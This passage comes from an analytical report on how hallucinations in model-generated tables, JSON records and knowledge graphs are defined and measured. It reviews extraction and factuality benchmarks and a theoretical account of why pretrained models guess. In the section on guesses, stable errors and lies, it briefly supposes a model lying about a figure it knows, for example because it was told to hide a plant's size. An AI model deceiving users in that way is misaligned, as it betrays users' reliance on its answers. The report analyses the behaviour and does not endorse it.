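R is the number of rows, Cᵢ is the number of cells in row i, and coverageᵢⱼ is the matched share of cell j in that row, from 0 to 1. For example, a Plant table might have two rows and the columns city, opened and staff. If the model writes 130 as the staff figure for Porto and the matcher finds no part of that figure in the text, one of that row's three cells is unmatched. If the other row is fully matched, the rate for the two rows is (0 + 1/3) / 2, or about 17%.

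Now suppose that the model swaps the staff figures:

| city | opened | staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 2019 | 110 |
| Porto | 2021 | 240 |

Both figures occur in the text, so every cell has full coverage and the hallucination rate is zero, even though the table has two false cells, one more than before. TEN's companion measure, the share of the input's letters and digits that appear in the table, does not detect the swap either. The metric would also count the correct total of 350 as hallucinated, although that hardly matters for TEN's own task, where every cell should be copied from the input.

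TEN's results suggest that this blind spot is large, since the version of the system with the lower hallucination rate got far fewer tables exactly right. In TEN, a language model drafts a table and rules check it for signs of damage, such as text in a column of numbers or two numbers in one cell. A second model turns the findings into advice for another draft. On PubTabNet, a collection of tables from scientific articles, the second model working without the rules brought the hallucination rate down to 11%, and 22.8% of the tables were exactly right. With the rules added, the hallucination rate was 14%, but 61.6% of the tables were exactly right. Some of the remaining errors concern layout, so misplaced values do not explain the whole gap.

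A checker finds the swap by testing the whole claim. The Corvo text contains "240", but it does not support "the Porto plant employs 240 people".

### Benchmarks of extraction

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), or SOB, tests whether models can fill a JSON record from a source. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues gave 21 models a context, a question and a schema. There were 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on scanned documents and 115 based on recorded meetings. Every model received the scans and recordings as written transcripts, so the scores do not reflect how well it sees or hears. The main measure is value accuracy:

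`value accuracy = |{p in G : G[p] = P[p]}| / |G|`

G is the set of fields in the reference record and P is the set in the model's record. The formula gives the share of reference fields whose values the model matched exactly. The best scores, each from a different model, were 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. Outputs had the correct form much more often than the correct content. GPT-5.4's output matched the schema in 99.97% of the text records, but only 48.6% of its records had every value correct. In one faulty record, the model wrote "25 to 35" for the ages of customers discussed in a meeting, when the meeting had discussed customers aged 15 to 35.

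The researchers also sell one of the models they tested, Interfaze-Beta. It came fifth on text with 82.1%, so the ranking does not look tilted in its favour, but their choice of tasks could still have favoured it without this being visible in the ranking.

SOB matches list items by position. If a model returned the correct Corvo tables with Porto above Lisbon, only 7 of the 15 values would match, although row order has no meaning in a database. The SOB paper defends this for receipts and timelines, where order matters, and lists it among the benchmark's limitations. SOB also penalizes extra fields. On text, a record scores zero if the F1 score for overlap between its fields and the reference's is below 0.95. The faulty Corvo output has all 15 expected fields and six extra ones, which gives an F1 of 0.83, so the Madrid row would reduce its value accuracy from 87% to zero.

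ExtractBench reports far worse results. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 PDFs, including credit agreements, research papers and company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People spent 67.9 hours writing the reference records. Only 51% of the 210 attempts produced valid JSON, and 4.6% of all fields passed. Where the JSON was valid, 72.9% of fields passed.

The gap in valid JSON comes mainly from the size of the task. Half of SOB's schemas have at most four or five top-level fields, and its answers are limited to 2,048 tokens. The schema for the SEC filings has 369 fields, and a complete answer takes about 24,400 tokens. No model produced a valid record for any of those filings, which account for 84% of field checks. Without them, the pass rate rises from 4.6% to 28.0%.

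The 103 invalid attempts contain no evidence of hallucination. In 41 cases the model returned nothing usable, and in 31 it left a stray comma that strict JSON parsers reject. Claude's limit of 100 pages per PDF blocked another 20, and the other 11 exceeded a length limit. All six models now have successors, which may well handle long output better.

The 72.9% figure is closer to a measure of faithfulness, though an imperfect one. It covers the easier documents, those for which models produced valid JSON. It can also understate accuracy, because ExtractBench scores a list as a single field. For sports results, 90% of attempts were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed, partly because discrepancies in a long list of athletes can fail the entire list.

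*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models, and GPT-4o for comparison, on extracting records from 995 short e-mails, such as support requests and equipment loans. It distinguishes missing keys, missing values (including nulls) and wrong values. The best open-weight model, Gemma3 27B, did as well as GPT-4o, and each got about half of the records completely right. More than 95% of these two models' faulty records contained a wrong value, and hardly any lacked a key.

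This benchmark cannot detect the error that produced Ana Reis, because every field has an answer in the text. The researchers had GPT-4o write the e-mails from fully populated records, then removed or corrected cases where the e-mail and the record disagreed. A model that fills every cell regardless of what the source contains would not lose points for doing so.

### When two values count as the same

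These scores differ partly because some benchmarks compare values more strictly than others. SOB requires identical text, so it rejects "First of December" where the reference has "December 1st", and an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN". In one of its records, the question is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality, and the schema includes a free-text field for the reasoning. A model that gets every fact right but words the reasoning differently matches five of six fields, or 83%, which happens to equal the best model's average on text.

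Marking paraphrases as wrong lowers the audio scores most, because the audio questions ask for things like key decisions and assigned tasks, which people can phrase in many ways. The best audio model scores 23.7% on SOB's stricter measure and 46.4% on its softer one, which gives partial credit for shared words. Even the softer measure gives paraphrases too little credit, so the 23.7% score does not mean that three-quarters of the values were hallucinated.

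Lenient scoring can miss errors. LLMStructBench gives text values partial credit by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. A value with no more than one wrong character in ten gets full credit. Dates in the loan requests have exactly ten characters, so a return date of 24.11.2023 instead of 23.11.2023 still gets full credit. This helps explain how Gemma3 27B could score 0.96 for values and keys while about half of its records contained an error. The benchmark also has a separate count of flawless records, which excludes any record with a wrong date.

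ExtractBench handles this best because its schema specifies a comparison for each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by a small margin, and a language model judges whether two names, such as "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation", mean the same thing. For Corvo, "Lisboa" could be accepted as the city, while the opening year and the staff figure would have to be exact. Someone has to choose these comparisons for every schema, and the judging model can make mistakes.

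### Restating records

Copying records ought to be the easiest of the three tasks, since the source already has the right form. Hoang tested this in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, running 50 queries under each of four conditions on a commercial travel assistant. The assistant received a saved list of real flights and only had to present it. In three conditions, a language model wrote out the list as a formatted table, as JSON or through the provider's own schema feature. It corrupted between 11% and 13% of the cells in each, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. In the fourth condition, software sent the records to the customer's screen without passing them through the model, so they could not change.

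The 11–13% figure probably overstates how often individual values change. According to Hoang's follow-up, the first study already scored a table as zero if it had the wrong number of rows. A table with one dropped flight therefore gets the same score as a table with every cell corrupted.

The follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), separates these errors. Hoang, who works for AwardWise, the company that runs the assistant, took flight lists for six routes and gave the model the first five rows, then more, each time asking it to show only the afternoon departures. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in 83% of trials with five rows and in 6% with 100 rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, was right in 67% of trials with 100 rows. When the model only translated the request into a filter and ordinary software selected the rows, all 93 answers were correct.

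Hoang then examined 99 failures by the version that wrote out the rows. In 96 of them, essentially every value was genuine but the selection of rows was wrong. In one case, the model was asked to show 74 flights and listed 55. It was then asked for the afternoon flights, of which there were 11. It filtered its own shortened list instead of the original and listed 45. The model invented flights only when a search had failed and it had no records to copy.

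Under the definition based on unsupported content, an incomplete list of 55 genuine flights contains no hallucination. The list is false only if its implied claim to be complete counts as part of the output, which it clearly should for a customer choosing a flight. Software can easily check completeness by comparing the number of rows and their keys with the original, but this check would miss a value that changed inside a row.

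These figures come from one company's assistant and from models that now have successors, and Hoang's results by model suggest that better models handle longer lists. If the records already exist in the right form, the safest design is to use them directly rather than have a model reproduce them.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

Many providers offer a mode that forces output to fit a schema. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of candidates with a probability for each. In constrained decoding, software converts the schema into a grammar. At every step, it removes the candidates that would break the grammar, and the model chooses among the rest. The model therefore cannot write "about a hundred" in the "staff" column if the schema requires a number there.

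The guarantee covers only the output's form. Both 110 and 130 are whole numbers, so either can pass. The guarantee applies only if the provider accepts the schema and the model finishes before it reaches its length limit. Rules that link different rows or tables, such as foreign keys, generally need a separate check, which the section on self-contradiction covers.

A badly designed schema can cause hallucinations. If "manager" is a required text field that cannot be null, and the source doesn't name the Lisbon plant's manager, the model has to write something and is likely to invent a plausible name. Allowing null gives the model a truthful option, though it may still invent a name.

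LLMStructBench provides the clearest evidence of how enforcing a schema changes the errors. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared a prompt that only described the schema with one that also enforced it. Across all models, enforcement cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18 and missing keys or values from 2,879 to 1,169. But wrong values and surplus keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and perfect records fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. Some of the new errors come from outputs that previously failed altogether and so had no values to count, but that does not explain why perfect records fell from 433 to 364 for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

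In SOB's trial of three models on the audio records, enforcing the schema changed value accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Hoang's first study likewise found that the provider's schema feature was no more faithful on average than a plain table, although it was more faithful on the longest lists.

On ExtractBench's large schemas, constrained decoding lowered the share of valid output from 51% to 37%, mainly because providers accept only some schemas. All of them rejected the résumé schema, for which ordinary prompting had produced valid records in 26 of 42 attempts. Where constrained decoding worked, the results were mixed. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements dropped from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Constrained decoding is worth using where software would otherwise fail on malformed output, but users still have to check the values.

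### Errors in the reference

All of these scores depend on the reference record being right. Singh and colleagues checked five random samples of 100 text records each and estimated that about 3% still contained an error. That is much less than the 17% of values that the best model missed, but more than the gap between the top five models on text, which score within one percentage point of each other.

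Other datasets may have worse references. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, report erroneous or inconsistent references in every public benchmark they examined. They work for Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such mistakes, and they give examples but no error rates. Their article is a reason to inspect a benchmark's references, but it does not establish how bad they are.

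In one group of test dialogues in Hoang's follow-up, the assistant that rewrote the records seemed to beat the one that left them to software, with 16 correct answers out of 27 against 14. Hoang doubted the result and found three defects in the reference answers and the scoring. Correcting them reversed the result. The assistant that rewrote the records then had 12 correct answers out of 25, and the other had all 25.

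## Content that is false about the world

Under a definition based on factuality, a hallucination is a claim that is false about the world, whatever any supplied document contains. Such a definition is needed because a model that reproduces its source perfectly also reproduces the source's mistakes, and because many chatbot users supply no source.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes an example for which the two definitions give different results. A user asks where the 2024 Summer Olympics took place according to a document that says they took place on Mars. The answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document, while "Mars" would be faithful but false.

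A model can get a fact about a real thing wrong, such as the headcount of Corvo's Porto plant, or make up the thing itself, such as a plant in Madrid. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from a nine-billion-parameter model, with their errors marked, suggests that the first kind of error is far more common. Contradicted facts account for 58.9% of the marked errors and fabricated content for 11.1%. Most of the rest are inconsistencies with context, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) puts under faithfulness, along with failures to follow instructions.

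### Judging against the training data

Bang and colleagues call an answer a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with what the model had access to, meaning the request and the training data. Suppose someone asks a model in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model's training data ends in September 2023. The answer "Tokyo, 2021" is false, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but it agrees with the training data, so they would not call it a hallucination. They would call "Cape Town" one, because that city has never hosted the Games. Their term for such an answer is extrinsic, but this report keeps the earlier meaning of that word.

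The main argument for separating invented content from outdated content is that they need different remedies. A model that invents a host city should be trained to abstain when it lacks the answer, whereas a model with old information needs newer information. This distinction is useful to a developer, but someone who loads a table into a database is no better off with an outdated value than with an invented one. A model trained in 2020 and asked today for Corvo's plants might list only Lisbon, an outdated answer that would mislead the user even though this definition doesn't count it as a hallucination.

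The definition is also hard to apply, because most companies do not disclose their training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in and assume that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats this as a strength of the benchmark, since it at least documents an assumption that other benchmarks leave implicit.

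Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, keep false statements within the definition of hallucination and use the training data to sort them:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the training data contained the false fact, or a true one that loses its meaning out of context.
- Type C: the training data contained neither, and the model overgeneralised.

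The types can overlap. Training data may contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya. If a model answers "Kenya", Ravichander and colleagues classify the error as both type A and type B. Bang and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination, because they accept any statement that some part of the training data supports. This is a serious defect in their definition for a user who wants a true answer.

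The mix of types varies by subject. When Llama models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in C4, a public collection of web text (type A). Invented Python packages were often type B. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of the made-up names appeared somewhere in the text searched, for instance as a private module in a project. When models described meetings between people who never lived at the same time, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the training data probably contained no such story.

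These results are tentative. Only OLMo had published its training data, so the researchers searched substitutes such as C4 for the other models. The 72% figure is based on 29 package names. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) is consistent with the senator result. It argues that failure to recall stored facts now limits factuality more than missing knowledge does.

### Checking one claim at a time

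A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so researchers split it into claims and check each one. HalluLens does this in its LongWiki test, which has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of a cyclone on Réunion. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model sets aside refusals.
2. A second model breaks the remaining answers into claims. From a sentence about the flag of the Japanese empress, it extracts that the flag has a chrysanthemum design, that its background is white and that it is square.
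3. Software finds Wikipedia pages that match names in the prompt, cuts them into passages and selects the five closest to each claim.
4. A model decides whether those passages support the claim.

Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. A model could raise it by writing one safe sentence, so the test also computes a recall:

`recall@32 = min(supported claims / 32, 1)`

An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.63. The final score is their harmonic mean, 0.70. This recall measures how many true claims the answer makes, not whether it includes the important ones.

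The choice of reference depends on the definition of hallucination. Bang and colleagues search only Wikipedia because a web search could return events later than the training data. When measuring factuality, access to those later events is a reason to prefer a web search.

Ravichander and colleagues use a different checker for each subject. They look up Python packages in the official package index and scientific references in the Semantic Scholar database, and they use language models where no index exists. Their hallucination score is the average share of unsupported claims in answers that are not refusals. On samples of 100, human annotators agreed with the model-based checkers 91% of the time for summaries but only 83% for historical meetings. A small difference between models on the historical meetings task therefore means little.

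A table cell doesn't need to be split, but it must be reworded as a sentence before a text checker can handle it. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) includes a prompt that combines a question and its answer into one sentence, so that "What sport does Kwak Hee-ju play?" and "Table tennis" become "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis". The same step turns the "staff" cell in the Porto row into "Corvo's Porto plant employs 110 people". The paper then tests whether a model can judge such claims from its own knowledge alone. This avoids a search, but a checker trained on the same websites as the model that wrote the claim may share its type B errors.

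### Questions answered from memory

Closed-book benchmarks test whether a model answers factual questions correctly without a source or a search tool. Most of the questions have short answers, so the task is fairly similar to filling in single table cells.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified* from an older OpenAI question set by removing duplicates, correcting wrong reference answers and balancing the topics, which left 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at first, with an F1 of 55.6. By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

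Models can score differently on such a test partly because some are more willing to answer. When Epoch AI ran *SimpleQA Verified* with only the questions as prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction not to abstain and retired the older scores. It also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions.

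HalluLens addresses that second problem by generating new questions for each evaluation. Its short-answer test uses 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia pages of varying prominence. GPT-4o declined 4% of them and got 45% of the rest wrong, while Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. Another test consists of questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and any description counts as a hallucination. All 13 models in the original study have successors.

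Cheng and colleagues also require Wikipedia to support every answer in the closed-book part of FACTS. They accept only questions that have an unchanging answer or give a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Tables often include values that change over time without dating them. The "staff" column for Corvo has no date, so 110 could be true one year and false the next.

AA-Omniscience has the most current scores. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had software write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. They tell the models to answer only if confident. A grading model then sorts each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. Two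 formulas summarise the results:

`net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions`

`hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)`

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the highest was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, later listed GPT-6 Astra first on the same version, with 44. In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, removing the public questions and those that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, all private, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

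On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Those two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because the leaderboard divides that 12% by the 21% of questions to which the model didn't give a fully correct answer. This rate estimates how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. HalluLens uses the same name for the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which would be about 13% here and estimates how often a reader who receives an answer gets a wrong one.

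The lowest rate in the first sense, 4%, belongs to Gemini 4 Carbon. Third lowest, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines most questions. A low rate is therefore compatible with knowing almost nothing, and anyone comparing models needs the accuracy as well. (How to reward a model for abstaining is a matter for the next section.)

### Tables and graphs written from memory

Suppose a user asks a model for the Corvo tables without supplying any text, and the correct tables from the first section describe the real company. If hallucination means false content, there are three kinds of error, and a fourth that depends on what the table implies. This division extends the text definitions and does not come from a published benchmark.

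| Error | Example | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| False cell | Porto has 130 staff | look up the value for that plant |
| Invented row | a plant in Madrid | look up whether the plant exists |
| False relation | the Porto plant belongs to another real company | look up the pair |
| Missing row | no row for Porto | compare with a complete list of plants |

In a knowledge graph, a false cell corresponds to a triple with a wrong value, and an invented row corresponds to a node for something that does not exist. A false relation links two real things that are not connected in that way. It is the hardest of the three errors to notice because a search for either thing will find it.

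Whether an error counts as a false cell or an invented row depends on how the checker matches rows. If a model writes "Madrid, 2021, 110", it may have given the Porto plant the wrong city, which is one false cell, or it may have invented a plant and left out a real one. If the plant does not exist, all six cells of the Madrid row in the faulty tables are wrong for the same reason, so it seems fairer to count one invented row than six false cells.

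HALoGEN's list tasks come close to testing whether models invent rows. One task asks how many items meet a condition and then asks for a list of them, such as planets whose names start with a given letter. Of the items GPT-4 listed, 63% were wrong. Another task asks for more items than exist, such as two continents with the letter "v" in their English names. GPT-4 complied with 39% of those requests. A template with five blank rows for Corvo's two plants would put the same pressure on a model to invent rows. Both results come from an old model, and Ravichander and colleagues did not measure how many correct items were missing.

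### When the reference has no entry

A checker who looks up a claim may find neither confirmation nor contradiction. The verdict then depends on whether the checker treats the reference as complete. Take the claim that Ana Reis manages the Lisbon plant:

| Reference for the Lisbon plant | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| lists Ana Reis as manager | true | true |
| lists no manager | false | unknown |
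| lists someone else, and a plant can have only one manager | false | false |
| lists someone else, and a plant can have several managers | false | unknown |

The third row needs a functional dependency, with the plant determining the manager. Without that rule, another person's name doesn't contradict hers.

None of this changes the earlier verdict on faithfulness, since her name is still missing from the Corvo text.

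A checker can decide separately for each column whether to assume a closed world, in which any claim missing from the source is false. Corvo's payroll file should list every employee, so if Ana Reis is missing from it, she almost certainly does not work there. A public database might cover the company's plants well but hardly cover its managers. The package index in HALoGEN suits a closed-world assumption because a package missing from it will not install in the usual way. Most encyclopaedias and knowledge graphs are too incomplete for this assumption, and a checker who applies it to them will count true claims as hallucinations.

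### Philosophers, a thesaurus and citations

Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested how well GPT-4.1 mini could write whole sets of records from memory. The largest test covered 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The model received their names in batches of 20 and had to fill in six fields for each, leaving a field empty if it did not know the answer. Boudourides compared the results with Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, using this rule:

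`match = same record AND same field AND equivalent value`

Ignoring case, two values are equivalent if one string contains the other or if they share enough of their parts, with a threshold of 0.6. Splitting at hyphens breaks a date into year, month and day, so two dates that differ only in the day still match.

The record for Kuno Fischer illustrates the rule. Wikidata gives his birth date as 23 July 1824, and the model wrote 22 April 1824. The date counts as a mismatch because only the year agrees. Wikidata lists no influences for him, so the two the model named, Hegel and Kant, also count as mismatches. The model's date contradicts Wikidata, whereas the influences are only missing from it and are plausible for a German historian of philosophy.

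Boudourides then looked up the unmatched values in DBpedia, a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia. The hallucination rate is the share of all generated values that neither source confirmed.

| Field | F1 against Wikidata | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 0.586 | 40.4% |
| Field of work | 0.236 | 80.3% |
| Death date | 0.217 | 73.1% |
| Birth date | 0.214 | 73.3% |
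| Place of birth | 0.136 | 80.3% |
| Influenced by | 0.103 | 89.6% |

The second check made little difference. DBpedia confirmed only seven of the 794 death dates that had failed against Wikidata. The paper's abstract gives hallucination rates above 93%, but that figure comes from an earlier version, which divided only by the unmatched values.

The dates are the best evidence of false content. A person has only one birth date, so a different date is wrong even in an open world, provided that Wikidata is right. The matching was also lenient, and requiring an exact match lowers the F1 for birth dates to 0.150. The highest rate, for influences, is the least convincing evidence. Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano as an influence on Carl Stumpf. The model wrote Franz Brentano, which fails the match even though Stumpf studied under Brentano. Boudourides acknowledges that a mismatch may be extra knowledge,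 a falsehood or a gap in the reference. The individual DBpedia responses no longer exist, so nobody can sort the cases now.

The second test used 30 entries from the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus*. The model received an entry's title and had to reconstruct its word lists and cross-references. Boudourides turned both versions into graphs and compared their nodes with the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared nodes divided by the number in either graph:

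`J = 305 / (2,708 + 1,066 − 305) = 0.088`

The prompt limited each list to between 10 and 20 items, while Roget's entries average 92 terms, so even if all 1,066 of the model's nodes had been in Roget's graph, J would have been only 0.39. The limit does not explain why 71.4% of the model's nodes had no counterpart, but old vocabulary explains some of them. The model recovered none of the 262 terms that the 1911 edition marks as obsolete, compared with 10.8% of the others. Under "Dextrality", where Roget lists words for the right-hand side, such as "starboard", the model wrote words for skill, such as "nimble", which are reasonable modern associations but misrepresent the book.

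In the third test, the model received the authors, title and year of 50 publications about COVID-19 and had to name up to 20 later works that cite each one. The bibliographic database Dimensions listed 638 such works. The model named 53, none of which matched a listed work, and gave no citing works for 36 publications. It also supplied 12 identifiers (DOIs) for the original publications, all wrong. Some of the omissions were probably unavoidable. For example, one citing article has a DOI from 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 mini in April of that year.

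All three tests used one small model and one answer per record. Current models would probably do much better, given how far scores on AA-Omniscience have risen. String matching also counts synonyms and translated names as errors.

### Can a graph be wrong when its triples look right?

Boudourides uses "structural hallucination" for output whose statements may be plausible or even correct individually but together misrepresent how a field is structured. He argues that checking each sentence cannot detect this.

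A knowledge graph is a set of triples, so a generated graph can differ from a correct one only if it contains a false triple or is missing one. If a text describes two publications accurately but wrongly implies that one was a reply to the other, the implied reply is a false relation, and a checker can test it once somebody has written it down. If two triples are plausible separately but cannot both be true, as when a graph lists two people as each other's father, at least one of them is false.

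The claim does hold for missing triples, because fact-checkers usually examine only what the model wrote. A graph of philosophical influence might contain every link from Kant and none from Hegel. Each triple would be true, but a reader who counted the links would conclude that Hegel influenced nobody. To find the omission, a checker needs a reference that is complete for that relation.

The thesaurus test offers little support for the claim. The two graphs have almost the same modularity (0.932 for Roget's and 0.944 for the model's), which measures how clearly a graph divides into clusters. But the prompt required a set of lists under each title, which produces a star-shaped cluster whatever the words are. Boudourides acknowledges this and declines to interpret the ranking of the most central terms, because the top terms come from the shortest lists. Checking single terms would have revealed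 the problem anyway, since 71.4% of the nodes were unmatched.

The citation test is better evidence. For 36 of the 50 publications, the model returned no citations, so it missed every link, but a checker who examined only its citations would find nothing false. In a closed world, these empty lists mean that nobody has cited the work, which is false, while in an open world they may mean only that the model lacked the information. The citation prompt, unlike the one for the philosophers, had no instruction to leave unknown fields empty, so an empty list could mean either.

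## Guesses stated as knowledge

Suppose a user asks a model how many people work at Corvo's Porto plant and supplies no source text. The model has no information about the plant and writes 110, which happens to be right. The answer is true and there is no source for it to contradict, so it is not a hallucination under definitions based on faithfulness or factuality. But the model was guessing, and its next guess will probably be wrong. On another view, a model hallucinates when it asserts something without a basis for it, so this answer counts as a hallucination even though it is true.

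OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) comes close to this view, but its definition covers only cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". That excludes the lucky 110 and wrong answers that the model marks as doubtful. The definition is easier to apply than one that depends on whether the model had a basis for its answer, because a checker can see whether an answer is false and unhedged but usually can't see what the model based it on.

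### Guesses, stable errors, doubts and lies

A wrong headcount for Porto can come about in several ways, which look the same in a single table.

| Case | Answers when someone asks repeatedly |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | 130, then 95, then 120 |
| Stable error | 130 every time |
| Expressed uncertainty | "I don't know", "perhaps 130", or null |
| Lie | 130, although the model has the correct figure and aims to mislead |

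According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model confabulates when it lacks the knowledge to answer but answers anyway, and its answers are incompatible because they don't reflect a stable belief. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues saw this when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

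A stable error is more like a false belief, though researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs. It may come from a mistake that many websites repeat or from an outdated figure.

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one believes to be false, normally to deceive. A wrong answer doesn't prove a lie, even if the model answers correctly when the question is rephrased. Kim and colleagues took their term "semantic illusion" from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's, and they aren't lying. To show that a model lied about Porto, an investigator would need evidence that it had the right figure available and gave another to mislead, for instance because someone had told it to hide the plant's size.

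### From checking outputs to producing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models guess. The same four researchers published a revised version with an added experiment in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their argument starts with a proof that a model can produce falsehoods after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a huge body of text, even if every sentence in that text is true.

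The proof compares producing valid outputs with telling valid outputs from errors. Take all plausible outputs and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E. Then set a sorting test in which half the examples are valid, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. The language model can serve as the sorter: it labels an output valid if it gives that output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the two tasks:

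`error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ`

The sorter can make two kinds of mistake, and each leads to false output:

- It accepts a false output. That output makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It rejects a valid output. A well-calibrated model gives all the outputs below the cut-off, taken together, the same probability as they have in the training data. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each is below the cut-off. The rest goes to errors.

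The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own outputs exceed the cut-off and how often outputs drawn from the training distribution do. Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains. They expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the data.

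A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid outputs, the right date and "I don't know". If the sorter misclassifies 10% of the test and δ is 0.02, the model's error rate must be at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 17%. The 0.20 is twice the sorter's error rate, and the 0.005 is 2/364, the ratio of valid outputs to wrong ones.

### Facts seen once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can judge words it has rarely seen. Birthdays don't, and a model that has never met a particular date can only guess it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

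`error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ`

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all.

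In the researchers' example, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in its training data. This leaves out the formula's correction terms. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.9% for a billion. The minimum can't be raised much further, because the researchers also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear once.

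The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the questions come from the same distribution as in training. Each answer must be random, independent of the others and written in only one way. The model must also be close to calibrated, and each question must have many more wrong answers than right ones. Relaxing some of these conditions, such as the absence of errors in the data, would probably make hallucination more common. However, a model that isn't calibrated can avoid hallucinating. For example, a program that looks up known answers and otherwise returns "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it imitates ordinary text badly. The researchers therefore call hallucination inevitable only for pretrained models, before later training changes their behaviour.

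Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that did not include prompts or the option of abstaining. As *Innovation* (2026) restates it, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of facts missing from the training data, with an error term. This error grows with the amount of training data and shrinks as the number of unseen statements rises, and when it is large the bound gives no information.

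Rare facts don't explain every hallucination. Models invent references to publications, although authors, journals and libraries repeat the details of real ones many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Models also miscount letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, and DeepSeek's reasoning model got the count right by spelling the word out.

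### Rows instead of sentences

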